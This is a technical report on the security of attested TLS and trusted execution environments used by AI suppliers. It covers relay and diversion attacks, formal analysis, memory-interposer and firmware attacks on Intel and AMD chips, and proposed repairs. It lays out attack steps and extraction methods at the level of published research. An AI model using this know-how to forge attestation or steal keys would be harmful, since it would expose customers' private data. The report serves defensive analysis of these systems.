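Two attacks make a client accept genuine evidence about the wrong machine. In a diversion attack, the client connects to a different server from the one it intended. That server may run the approved software in a real TEE and so produce valid evidence, but it could be in another country or in the attacker's own building.

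Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, found diversion attacks on Intel's RA-TLS and on a draft internet standard for attested TLS. Both protocols send the evidence in place of the usual certificate. The client can therefore confirm that it has reached an approved machine, but not that the machine belongs to its supplier. Sending an ordinary certificate alongside the evidence restores that check, as long as the attacker has not stolen the certificate's key.

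In a relay attack, the client's connection ends at the attacker's own machine, which needs no TEE.

1. The client connects to the attacker and sends a nonce.
2. The attacker opens a second connection to a genuine server and forwards the nonce.
3. The genuine server returns valid evidence containing that nonce.
4. The attacker passes the evidence to the client.
5. The client accepts the evidence and sends its private data to the attacker.

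The attacker can also forward the client's requests to the genuine server and return its answers, so the client notices nothing. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this an endpoint-substitution relay.

### Nonces, keys and shared secrets

The relay above succeeds because the evidence contains only the nonce, and anybody can forward a nonce. A stronger design also includes the server's public key, so the attacker would have to steal the matching private key to prove possession of it during the handshake. But an attacker who steals the key can sign the client's handshake and get fresh evidence from the genuine server whenever a client asks for it.

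The session's shared secret is harder to misuse because each connection has its own. In TLS 1.3, the two sides usually create this secret with a Diffie-Hellman exchange. Each side picks a private number, raises an agreed base to that power and sends the remainder after division by an agreed prime. Take the base 5 and the prime 23, which is far too small for real use. The client picks 6 and the server picks 10:

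client sends 5⁶ mod 23 = 8

server sends 5¹⁰ mod 23 = 9

secret = 9⁶ mod 23 = 8¹⁰ mod 23 = 3

An attacker in the middle has to run two exchanges. If the attacker picks 7 for both, it sends 5⁷ mod 23 = 17 to each side, and the secrets are

client and attacker: 8⁷ mod 23 = 12

attacker and server: 9⁷ mod 23 = 4

The genuine server now puts H(nonce ‖ 4) in its evidence, but the client expects H(nonce ‖ 12), so it rejects the evidence. A stolen signing key would not help the attacker, because neither secret depends on that key.

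### The ProVerif analysis

In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) tested designs that send the evidence during the TLS handshake. They used ProVerif, which, like Tamarin, searches a model of a protocol for attacks. They started from a version in which they had already fixed the diversion attacks, so that any attack they found would be a separate problem.

They tested seven ways of binding the evidence to the connection and found relay attacks on all of them. Four of the seven use a nonce, the server's public key or both.

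| What the evidence contains | What a relay needs | Where it was in use |
|---|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Only the ability to forward messages | The first design of Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp |
| Separate attestation nonce | Only the ability to forward messages | No named system |
| Server's public key | The matching private key | No named system |
| Attestation nonce and public key | The matching private key | Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium project and Meta's revised design |

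The other three use an "early exporter", alone or in combination. Both sides compute this value from the client's opening message, before the session has a shared secret.

The researchers asked whether the client and server always agree on a secret when they agree on the evidence. If the client accepts evidence e in a session with secret x, and the server produced e in a session with secret y, then x should equal y. They tested this for three values:

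1. the Diffie-Hellman secret;
2. the key that protects the client's last handshake message;
3. the key that protects the client's data afterwards.

Success at a higher level implies success at the lower ones. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026) reports that all seven failed even at level 1. The security company Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's design without finding these attacks, and according to Sardar, its review did not use formal methods.

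The researchers also proposed a repair within the handshake that reaches level 2. They argue that no repair within the handshake can reach level 3, because the server sends its evidence before its final handshake message, and the key for the client's data depends on the whole handshake up to that message. A client that wants evidence about that key must therefore wait until the server has finished its part of the handshake.

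### How serious the flaw is

CVE-2026-33697 is the relay attack's entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The entry, as reproduced by OpenCVE (2026), covers Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on AMD and Intel hardware and gives a severity of 7.5 out of 10. An attacker must first extract the server's temporary TLS private key. The entry lists three ways to do this: physical access, side channels, and transient execution attacks, which exploit the instructions that a processor runs in advance. It records no known exploitation, and there was no patch when the entry appeared.

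Sardar and colleagues stress that the attack works "even without physical access". This is consistent with the entry, since attackers can run some side-channel and transient execution attacks through software. They also describe other ways a key could leak. A virtual machine restored from a copy may generate the same "random" key twice, and some AMD Zen 5 processors could return insufficiently random numbers while reporting success. A supplier might also generate the key elsewhere and send it to the server, which gives attackers another place to steal it.

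A participant in a March 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) asked why the analysis considers only a leak of this key, when a different key might leak instead. The minutes, the IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting*, also record that Markus Rudy cited the Diffie-Hellman exchange as a counter-example to the idea that everything is lost once a private key leaks. In ordinary TLS 1.3, somebody who steals a server's signing key can impersonate the server but cannot read its sessions with honest clients. Customers use attestation because they do not trust the machine's operator, so it is reasonable to want it to limit the damage further.

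Vendors emphasise the parts of the system that the flaw does not affect. *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (Van Lare, 2026) argues that the flaw lies in one way of combining attestation with TLS, and that the hardware root of trust and attestation itself still work. Van Lare's employer, Anjuna, sells an alternative, but the point is correct, because the research assumes sound hardware. Even so, the flaw can send a customer's data to the wrong machine.

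Sardar and colleagues compare the score of 7.5 with lower scores for attacks on the hardware, such as 5.3 for BadRAM and 2.5 for TDXdown, and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links. This comparison is not strong evidence, because AMD and Intel scored those two attacks themselves, and two other hardware attacks on the list, WireTap and TEE.fail, have no score.

The design of the binding matters more than the score. Binding the evidence to the nonce alone is a serious flaw, because an attacker can then relay the evidence without stealing a key. Binding it to the server's public key as well makes the attack much harder, and if the server replaces that key often, a stolen one is useful for less time. A customer should ask which values the evidence contains and how long the key lasts.

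### Three repairs

The most direct fix is to attest after the handshake, when both sides have the session's final secrets and the evidence can include a value derived from them. Sardar and others have proposed a protocol for this that uses exported authenticators, an existing TLS feature for proving further facts over an open connection. The server can also attest again later without reconnecting. The client's software must not send private data until it has checked the evidence.

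This protocol is still undergoing formal analysis. At the March meeting, Jonathan Hoyland explained that exported authenticators are not bound to one another. If a server attests twice on one connection, the protocol alone does not guarantee that both reports come from the same device. Sardar expects runtime measurements from a TPM to supply that link.

Gu and colleagues published a second repair, TLSLatch, in September 2026. It leaves the application and its TLS software unchanged. A program in the confidential virtual machine reads the number the server sends in the Diffie-Hellman exchange, and the TEE signs a hash of it. Another program, on the client's machine, lets the opening message through but holds everything else until it has verified the evidence.

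In the small example, the evidence would cover the server's number, 9. An attacker who sends the client 17 fails the check, and one who sends 9 passes it but cannot compute the secret without the server's private number. The design therefore departs from the advice of Sardar and colleagues, who argue that evidence must include a shared secret to prevent relays. Gu and colleagues argue that the public number is enough if the observing program endorses only numbers that the protected server generated and still uses. Their written proof assumes that this program, the kernel and the TLS software are all sound. It also covers only full handshakes, so a service would have to switch off TLS's shortcuts for returning clients.

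In tests on Hygon CSV, a Chinese technology for confidential virtual machines, TLSLatch took 57% to 66% less time on 1 KB requests than a design that puts the application's TLS connection inside a second, attested one. On 64 MB requests, it took 44% to 82% less time than a design based on an Alibaba Cloud service, which encrypts the data twice. A faster batch mode checks many connections together, but only after the client may have sent its data, so it can reveal a relay but not prevent one.

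The third repair is to give secrets only to machines that have passed attestation. In Van Lare's version, each TEE attests before any session exists, receives a shared secret and then uses it to authenticate connections. An attacker's ordinary computer never gets the secret. Diversion attacks are still possible, although Van Lare claims otherwise, because the wrong server can be a genuine TEE with the approved software, which would pass attestation and receive the secret too. The owner must therefore also restrict which machines may have it. Birkholz and colleagues similarly note that a healthy laptop from the right manufacturer does not necessarily belong to the company.

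| Repair | What a relay attacker would have to steal | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation after the handshake | The secrets of that session | Software must wait for the evidence, and formal analysis is unfinished |
| TLSLatch | The server's private number for that session | Relies on the observing program, and excludes resumed sessions |
| Secrets only for attested machines | The provisioned secret | One leak affects every session until the owner replaces the secret |

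With the third repair, delivery of the secret also has to be safe from relays. The owner can encrypt the secret to a public key that appears in the evidence, as the key service for model weights did.

None of these repairs helps if the approved software itself leaks data, or if a gateway decrypts the traffic before it reaches the TEE. Ritz (2026), in *SEAT Proxies*, explains that when a proxy ends the client's TLS connection, the server's evidence is tied to its session with the proxy and no longer to the client's connection. A supplier with such a gateway needs to either add a second layer of encryption that reaches the TEE or have the gateway pass the original connection through.

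### Vendors' changes and the SEAT group

Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* acknowledged the limitations and set out a plan for repairs. The Confidential Computing Consortium's project closed its code repository in July 2026. In September, Privasys, another affected vendor, switched to attestation after the handshake. That month, Sardar and colleagues wrote that Contrast and Meta's system were still vulnerable.

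The IETF's Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) working group first met in November 2025. Sardar (2026) describes it as the first IETF group whose charter calls for formal analysis. Its chairs want agreement on use cases before they compare solutions. At the March meeting, 19 of the 26 people who answered a poll had not read the latest draft on attestation during the handshake, although its author was asking the group to adopt it.

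The older draft standard was withdrawn by its authors in July. Its successor adds attestation after the handshake so that a server can attest again. Sardar and colleagues object that if this later step is what prevents relays, the earlier one only adds complexity. Participants also disagree about whether the group's charter covers the draft's changes to how TLS derives its keys.

According to the IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, the group had adopted only the document on use cases by late September 2026. The proposals for attestation during and after the handshake were both still individual drafts, so a vendor advertising "standard" attested TLS could not have meant a finished SEAT standard.

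## How far the hardware can be relied on

All the verifier's checks assume that only a genuine chip, working as designed, could have signed the evidence. Since 2024, researchers have found several ways to break this assumption, one of which uses equipment costing less than $50.

### From the chip to its maker

AMD's certificate chain for confidential virtual machines has three levels, as *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) describes.

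1. AMD keeps its root key in HSMs and uses it only to sign one intermediate key for each processor family.
2. The intermediate key signs a certificate for each chip's own key, called the VCEK.
3. The VCEK signs the attestation reports. The chip derives this key from secrets fused into its silicon and from the versions of its firmware.

Intel's chain has an extra link. Intel certifies a provisioning key for each machine, that key signs an attestation key, and the attestation key signs the reports. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) points out that Intel's attestation key is encrypted in main memory. AMD's key belongs to a separate secure processor on the chip.

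An attacker who extracts the provisioning key from one Intel server can create an attestation key on any computer and sign it with the stolen key. They can then use the attestation key to sign a report containing the measurement c41d, the customer's nonce and the attacker's own public key. The report passes every check in the verifier's policy, whatever code the computer is running, because the measurement is just a number that the attacker can choose.

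A forger who steals a chip's key cannot pass as a different chip, because Intel's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from. If a supplier used one leaked key for 200 servers, the evidence from all 200 would therefore identify the same chip. Verifiers should compare chip identities across a fleet, which takes almost no effort.

### What a firmware update can repair

AMD designed the VCEK so that a leak from old firmware would not endanger newer firmware. The chip starts with a root secret and hashes it repeatedly, using fewer hashes for newer versions. In simplified form, with s₂₅₅ as the root secret:

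s₇ = H(s₈), s₆ = H(s₇), s₅ = H(s₆)

Firmware version 6 receives s₆. An attacker who breaks into that version can compute s₅, but would have to reverse the hash function to get s₇. Once AMD has fixed the flaw with version 7, a verifier that requires version 7 is safe from anyone who holds s₆.

This protection fails if the root secret leaks, because anyone who has it can compute the key for every version. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used software alone to extract the root secret from Milan, the first generation of AMD server processors with SEV-SNP. Their attacker controls the host and can rewrite the firmware stored on the motherboard, which an administrator can often do remotely. They ran their own code on the secure processor through a flaw that AMD had briefly acknowledged in 2021, then exploited missing write protection on the fuses to recover the secret.

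Requiring a minimum firmware version does not help here, since the forger can claim any version. AMD uses a different intermediate key for each processor family, so a verifier can reject all Milan processors. That is the safest policy if the customer distrusts the host.

### Attacks through the memory modules

Server TEEs encrypt main memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result. They also lack a freshness check, so the processor cannot detect when memory returns an old value. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel's earlier design for ordinary PCs avoided this weakness but could protect only 512 MB, while the server version can protect 1 TB.

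Someone who can observe or interfere with the memory can exploit these weaknesses. Most of the attacks below use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Platforms | Equipment | Access needed | What the attack exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | AMD SEV-SNP | About $10 | Brief access to a memory module | Data, and false attestation without the key |
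| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Under $50 | Interposer | Data on both, Intel's provisioning key, and false attestation on AMD |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 | About $1,000 | Interposer | Intel's attestation key |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Interposer and control of the operating system | Intel's provisioning key; on AMD, keys inside a virtual machine |
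| DDRop (September 2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP | Under $200 | Brief access for an interposer, and control of the server's software | The memory protection; the processor accepts old data as current |

BadRAM made a memory module misreport its size, so that two addresses led to the same memory. Intel and AMD responded with firmware that checks for this at start-up. Battering RAM creates the same overlap after start-up, and it bypassed attestation on fully updated AMD systems, according to the researchers' summary in CySecStream (2026).

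In WireTap and TEE.fail, the attacker only observes the encrypted traffic. Identical data looks identical when encrypted, so the attacker can gradually work out what the encrypted values mean. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, gives attack times of under 45 minutes for WireTap and about 15 minutes for TEE.fail. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, gives three minutes for TEE.fail. Either TEE.fail figure is short enough for the attack to be carried out during a maintenance visit.

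Chuang and colleagues had to modify the operating system to route the data they wanted onto the one memory channel they could watch. The Intel machines from which they extracted keys had Intel's highest status, "UpToDate". On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they recovered signing keys from a cryptographic library inside a confidential virtual machine but not AMD's attestation key, probably because AMD keeps that key in a different place than Intel does. An attacker could still steal the private key that protects an AMD customer's connection.

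### Borrowed GPU evidence

In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's attestation without extracting a key from an NVIDIA GPU. They presented genuine NVIDIA evidence from another computer as their own while running two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, without any TEE protection.

The GPU's report shows that a genuine GPU in confidential mode exists somewhere. Only the hash in the CPU's report, 52ce in the earlier example, ties that GPU to the server. An attacker with a stolen Intel key can forge the CPU's report and insert the hash of any GPU report. Evidence from both Intel and NVIDIA therefore doesn't give a customer two independent guarantees, because the link between them depends entirely on Intel's key.

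### Attacks on AMD without physical access

Researchers also published several software attacks on SEV-SNP in 2026. All of them assume an attacker who controls the hypervisor, the host software that runs the virtual machines. SEV-SNP is supposed to protect against such an attacker.

| Attack | Processors | Control needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp (January) | Zen 1 to Zen 5 | Host software | Runs the attacker's code inside the virtual machine |
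| Fabricked | Some Zen 5 products | Hypervisor and BIOS | False attestation and hidden debug mode |
| BreakFAST | Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Hypervisor | False attestation and debug mode |
| Staleus | Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Hypervisor | Debug mode, with full access to the virtual machine's memory |
| Mior (November) | AMD EPYC server processors | Hypervisor and BIOS | Reads and changes memory, and fakes the signed report |
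| Skyfall (November) | AMD EPYC server processors | Hypervisor | Reads data |

*Fabricked*, *BreakFAST* and *Staleus* all interfere with the connections between AMD's secure processor and the rest of the chip. *Fabricked* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) made some of the secure processor's writes disappear while the processor was setting up the table that keeps the host out of protected memory. *BreakFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) made the processor itself switch off a protection, in 1 to 25 milliseconds. *Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) made the processor work with outdated data.

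In Fabricked and BreakFAST, the chip's key stays secret, but the secure processor uses it to sign false information. The verifier's check that debug mode is off may also pass. Schlüter and colleagues found that none of SEV-SNP's own mechanisms detected their debug-mode attack.

AMD accepts that Staleus falls within its threat model but disagrees with Schlüter and Shinde about how easy the attack is. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* says that a practical attack depends on precise timing, whereas Schlüter and Shinde report success every time on two processor models. The severity scores for these attacks are moderate. Sardar and colleagues list 5.9 out of 10 for Fabricked, 4.0 for Staleus, and 4.2 and 5.9 for the two flaws behind BreakFAST. These scores are lower partly because the scoring system counts the need for administrator rights as an obstacle, but that requirement doesn't protect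 a customer who distrusts the administrator.

The longer list of attacks on AMD does not show that Intel is safer. Schlüter and colleagues considered Intel but studied AMD because Intel's equivalent checks are proprietary and undocumented.

Firmware updates can fix flaws of this kind, and the verifier can then require the new version, but the updates take time to reach servers. According to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* (2026), AMD dated its Mior firmware August but planned to give server makers the complete platform update only in December. A version number may also fail to show whether a server has the fix. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), which covers a different flaw, notes that a Milan update left the boot loader's version unchanged, and lists a separate information bit for the fix. A verifier's owner should read each bulletin to learn which field shows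 that a server has the update.

### Physical access and the vendors' threat model

AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP and that it plans no mitigation for TEE.fail. It gave the same answer a month earlier in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025). Intel (2025) stresses that the researchers behind WireTap and Battering RAM assumed direct access to the hardware. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update, so these attacks will work as long as the machines stay in use.

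The vendors' position is reasonable for a company that rents a confidential virtual machine from a large cloud provider. Ritual's essay describes Google's armed guards and biometric checks, and points out that several people would have to cooperate to fit an interposer there. Any of them might leave traces or report the attempt.

The assumption that nobody tampers with the hardware is much less reasonable for an AI supplier that owns its data centre. The supplier's technicians can open the servers whenever they like, and an interposer costs far less than one of the GPUs. The supplier may also have a motive to tamper, such as saving money by serving a smaller model. The evidence is then sound only if the supplier chooses not to tamper with its own machines.

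Blockchain networks had this problem first because many let strangers contribute servers. WireTap recommended that such networks stop treating arbitrary newcomers as trusted nodes. The essay found that every network that published a response already had other admission controls or added them.

Attestation is more reliable when an AI supplier rents its servers than when it owns them. A supplier that rents has no access to the memory slots, and the cloud provider has little to gain from swapping the supplier's model. A customer should therefore ask who owns the machines, as well as which chips they contain.

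### Proof of who operates the machine

Ordinary attestation does not show whether a chip is in a cloud provider's data centre. According to the Ritual essay, in mid-2026 Google published the firmware for its confidential virtual machines but did not sign a statement that a particular Intel or AMD chip was in its data centres. Anyone could therefore run the same firmware at home and obtain evidence that looked the same.

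TEE Anchor, which Sakurai published in September 2026, adds a certificate from the organisation that operates the machine. The following example shows how it works, using invented chip identities.

1. The organisation checks the vendor's evidence for one of its machines and reads the chip's identity, 4f7a.
2. It signs a certificate containing 4f7a and publishes it.
3. The verifier attests the machine as usual and takes the chip's identity from the verified evidence.
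4. The verifier checks that the organisation has certified this identity and has not revoked the certificate.

Suppose an attacker extracts a key from chip b310 in their own server. They can forge the measurements, but Intel's certificate still identifies the chip as b310, which the organisation never certified. Checking the chip's identity against the organisation's certified chips adds about 5 milliseconds. Sakurai's prototype supports Intel, AMD and Arm, although the Arm tests used an emulator because no production hardware was available.

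The certificate shows that the organisation registered the chip, but not where the chip is today. Sakurai excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's machines. If the supplier owns the servers and signs its own certificates, TEE Anchor adds no protection against the supplier. Somebody the customer has more reason to trust, such as an independent data-centre company, has to sign them instead.

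| Method | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD, for a registered cloud provider | AMD chips and cloud providers only |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel chips only |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, through a TPM | Attacks on the TPM, and 300 to 550 ms per TPM report |
| Proof of Cloud | An alliance, after witnesses have inspected the machine | Somebody has to inspect every machine |
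| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Depends on that organisation's physical security |

The Ritual essay said in June that the tools for Intel's method had not shipped, but Sakurai reports that Intel now includes them in its attestation software. Microsoft Azure and AWS Nitro already sign attestations for their machines. But Nitro has no memory encryption, so a customer who chooses it for a small monitor must trust Amazon's staff as well as Amazon's signature.

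### Evidence from two vendors

A customer could also require evidence from two chip makers. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of being able to forge Intel's evidence and an independent 5% chance of being able to forge AMD's.

accept either: 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%

require both: 0.05² = 0.25%

Accepting an attestation from either of two vendors is less secure than relying on one vendor, because an attacker can choose the weaker of the two. Requiring attestations from both makes forgery twenty times less likely than with one vendor, but it reduces availability. If each system is unavailable 1% of the time, a service that needs both is unavailable 1.99% of the time.

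Independence is a doubtful assumption, though, because deterministic encryption exposed both makers to the same kind of attack. Suppose there is a 3% chance of a flaw that defeats both. To keep each vendor's total at 5%, each must also have a 2.06% chance of a separate flaw:

one vendor: 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.0206 ≈ 5%

both vendors: 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.0206² ≈ 3.04%

Using a second vendor now lowers the risk only from 5% to about 3%. The reduction may be even smaller if both machines are in the same supplier's building, because anyone who can open one can open the other.

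The two pieces of evidence must also cover the same work. One way to ensure this is to run each request on an Intel server and an AMD server with different operators, and compare the answers. As the Ritual essay argues, this protects integrity, because one honest operator is enough to reveal a discrepancy. But both servers hold the prompt, so the chance of a leak rises to the 9.75% of the "either" case. The operators could split the secret so that neither holds all of it, but computing on split secrets is much slower. For AI models, the comparison must allow for rounding differences between machines.

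Using two vendors is therefore sensible for a public audit, where a false score is the main danger, but a poor choice for private chats.

### Revocation, seals and open hardware

Revoking a leaked key's certificate works only if somebody discovers the leak. A supplier that attacked its own server would have no reason to report the leak. Revocation is more useful after a researcher publishes a flaw or a stolen key appears in public. Sakurai adds that an organisation can revoke its own certificates faster than the chip maker can. With Intel's method, a factory reset also gives the machine a new identity, so endorsements of the old one no longer apply.

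Tamper-evident enclosures address the physical attack. A seal shows an inspector that somebody has opened the server, and a stronger design erases its keys when opened. The seal is useful only if the inspector does not work for the suspect and returns often enough. Data centres regularly replace failed memory modules, so each repair needs a witness or a new seal. The Proof of Cloud alliance includes tamper-evident radio tags among its measures for registering machines, but the Ritual essay found that the alliance's continuous monitoring was not yet in use.

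Open hardware would let outsiders inspect the chip's design instead of relying on Intel or AMD. The Trustless TEE Initiative is working on a chip that regenerates its key from tiny variations in its silicon, which probing tends to destroy. The programme for this key mechanism alone takes four years. Outsiders cannot tell from an open design whether the factory followed it, so the initiative is also developing ways to inspect finished chips without damaging them.

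### The signatures themselves

An attacker who broke the signature algorithm would not need physical access to a chip. Shen and Qin note that AMD's VCEK uses ECDSA, a signature method based on elliptic curves, and *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* says that Intel's attestation key does too. A large enough quantum computer could calculate an ECDSA private key from the public one. Post-quantum signatures, such as the US standard ML-DSA, are designed to prevent this.

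The move to post-quantum attestation is at an early stage. Version 2.0 of Caliptra, an open root-of-trust design backed by AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, supports ML-DSA, but the Intel and AMD reports described here still depend on ECDSA. A full move requires post-quantum signatures at every link, from the vendor's root certificate to the report, because one old link would leave the chain open to forgery. It also requires verifiers that can check the new signatures.

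On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* names no algorithms, so nobody can conclude from it that ECDSA or any other attestation signature is broken. The companies say that they see no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards. But any signature algorithm may fail one day, so a customer should ask a supplier which algorithm signs each link in the attestation chain and when it will change.

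A future break would affect some records more than others. A customer who checked a fresh report in 2026 would still have been right to accept it. But a signed audit score from 2026 would lose much of its value in a later dispute, because by then someone could forge one. An entry in a transparency log would help by showing that the score existed before the break.

### Matching the hardware to the adversary

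The right root of trust depends on who might cheat and what they can reach.

| Adversary | What they control | Adequate root of trust |
|---|---|---|
| Outside intruder | Some of the server's software | A TPM with measured boot, or a TEE |
| Rogue administrator | All the host's software and perhaps its BIOS, but not the building | A TEE with current firmware, on a processor family whose root secret has not leaked |
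| Cloud host | The software, the firmware and the building | No current Intel or AMD server chip alone. For integrity, a second host with a different operator; for secrecy, either trust in the host or secrets split between hosts |
| Owner of the machine | Everything, with unlimited time to tamper | No current Intel or AMD server chip alone. Either an independent party keeps the machine and certifies its chip, or inspectors seal it and return to check |
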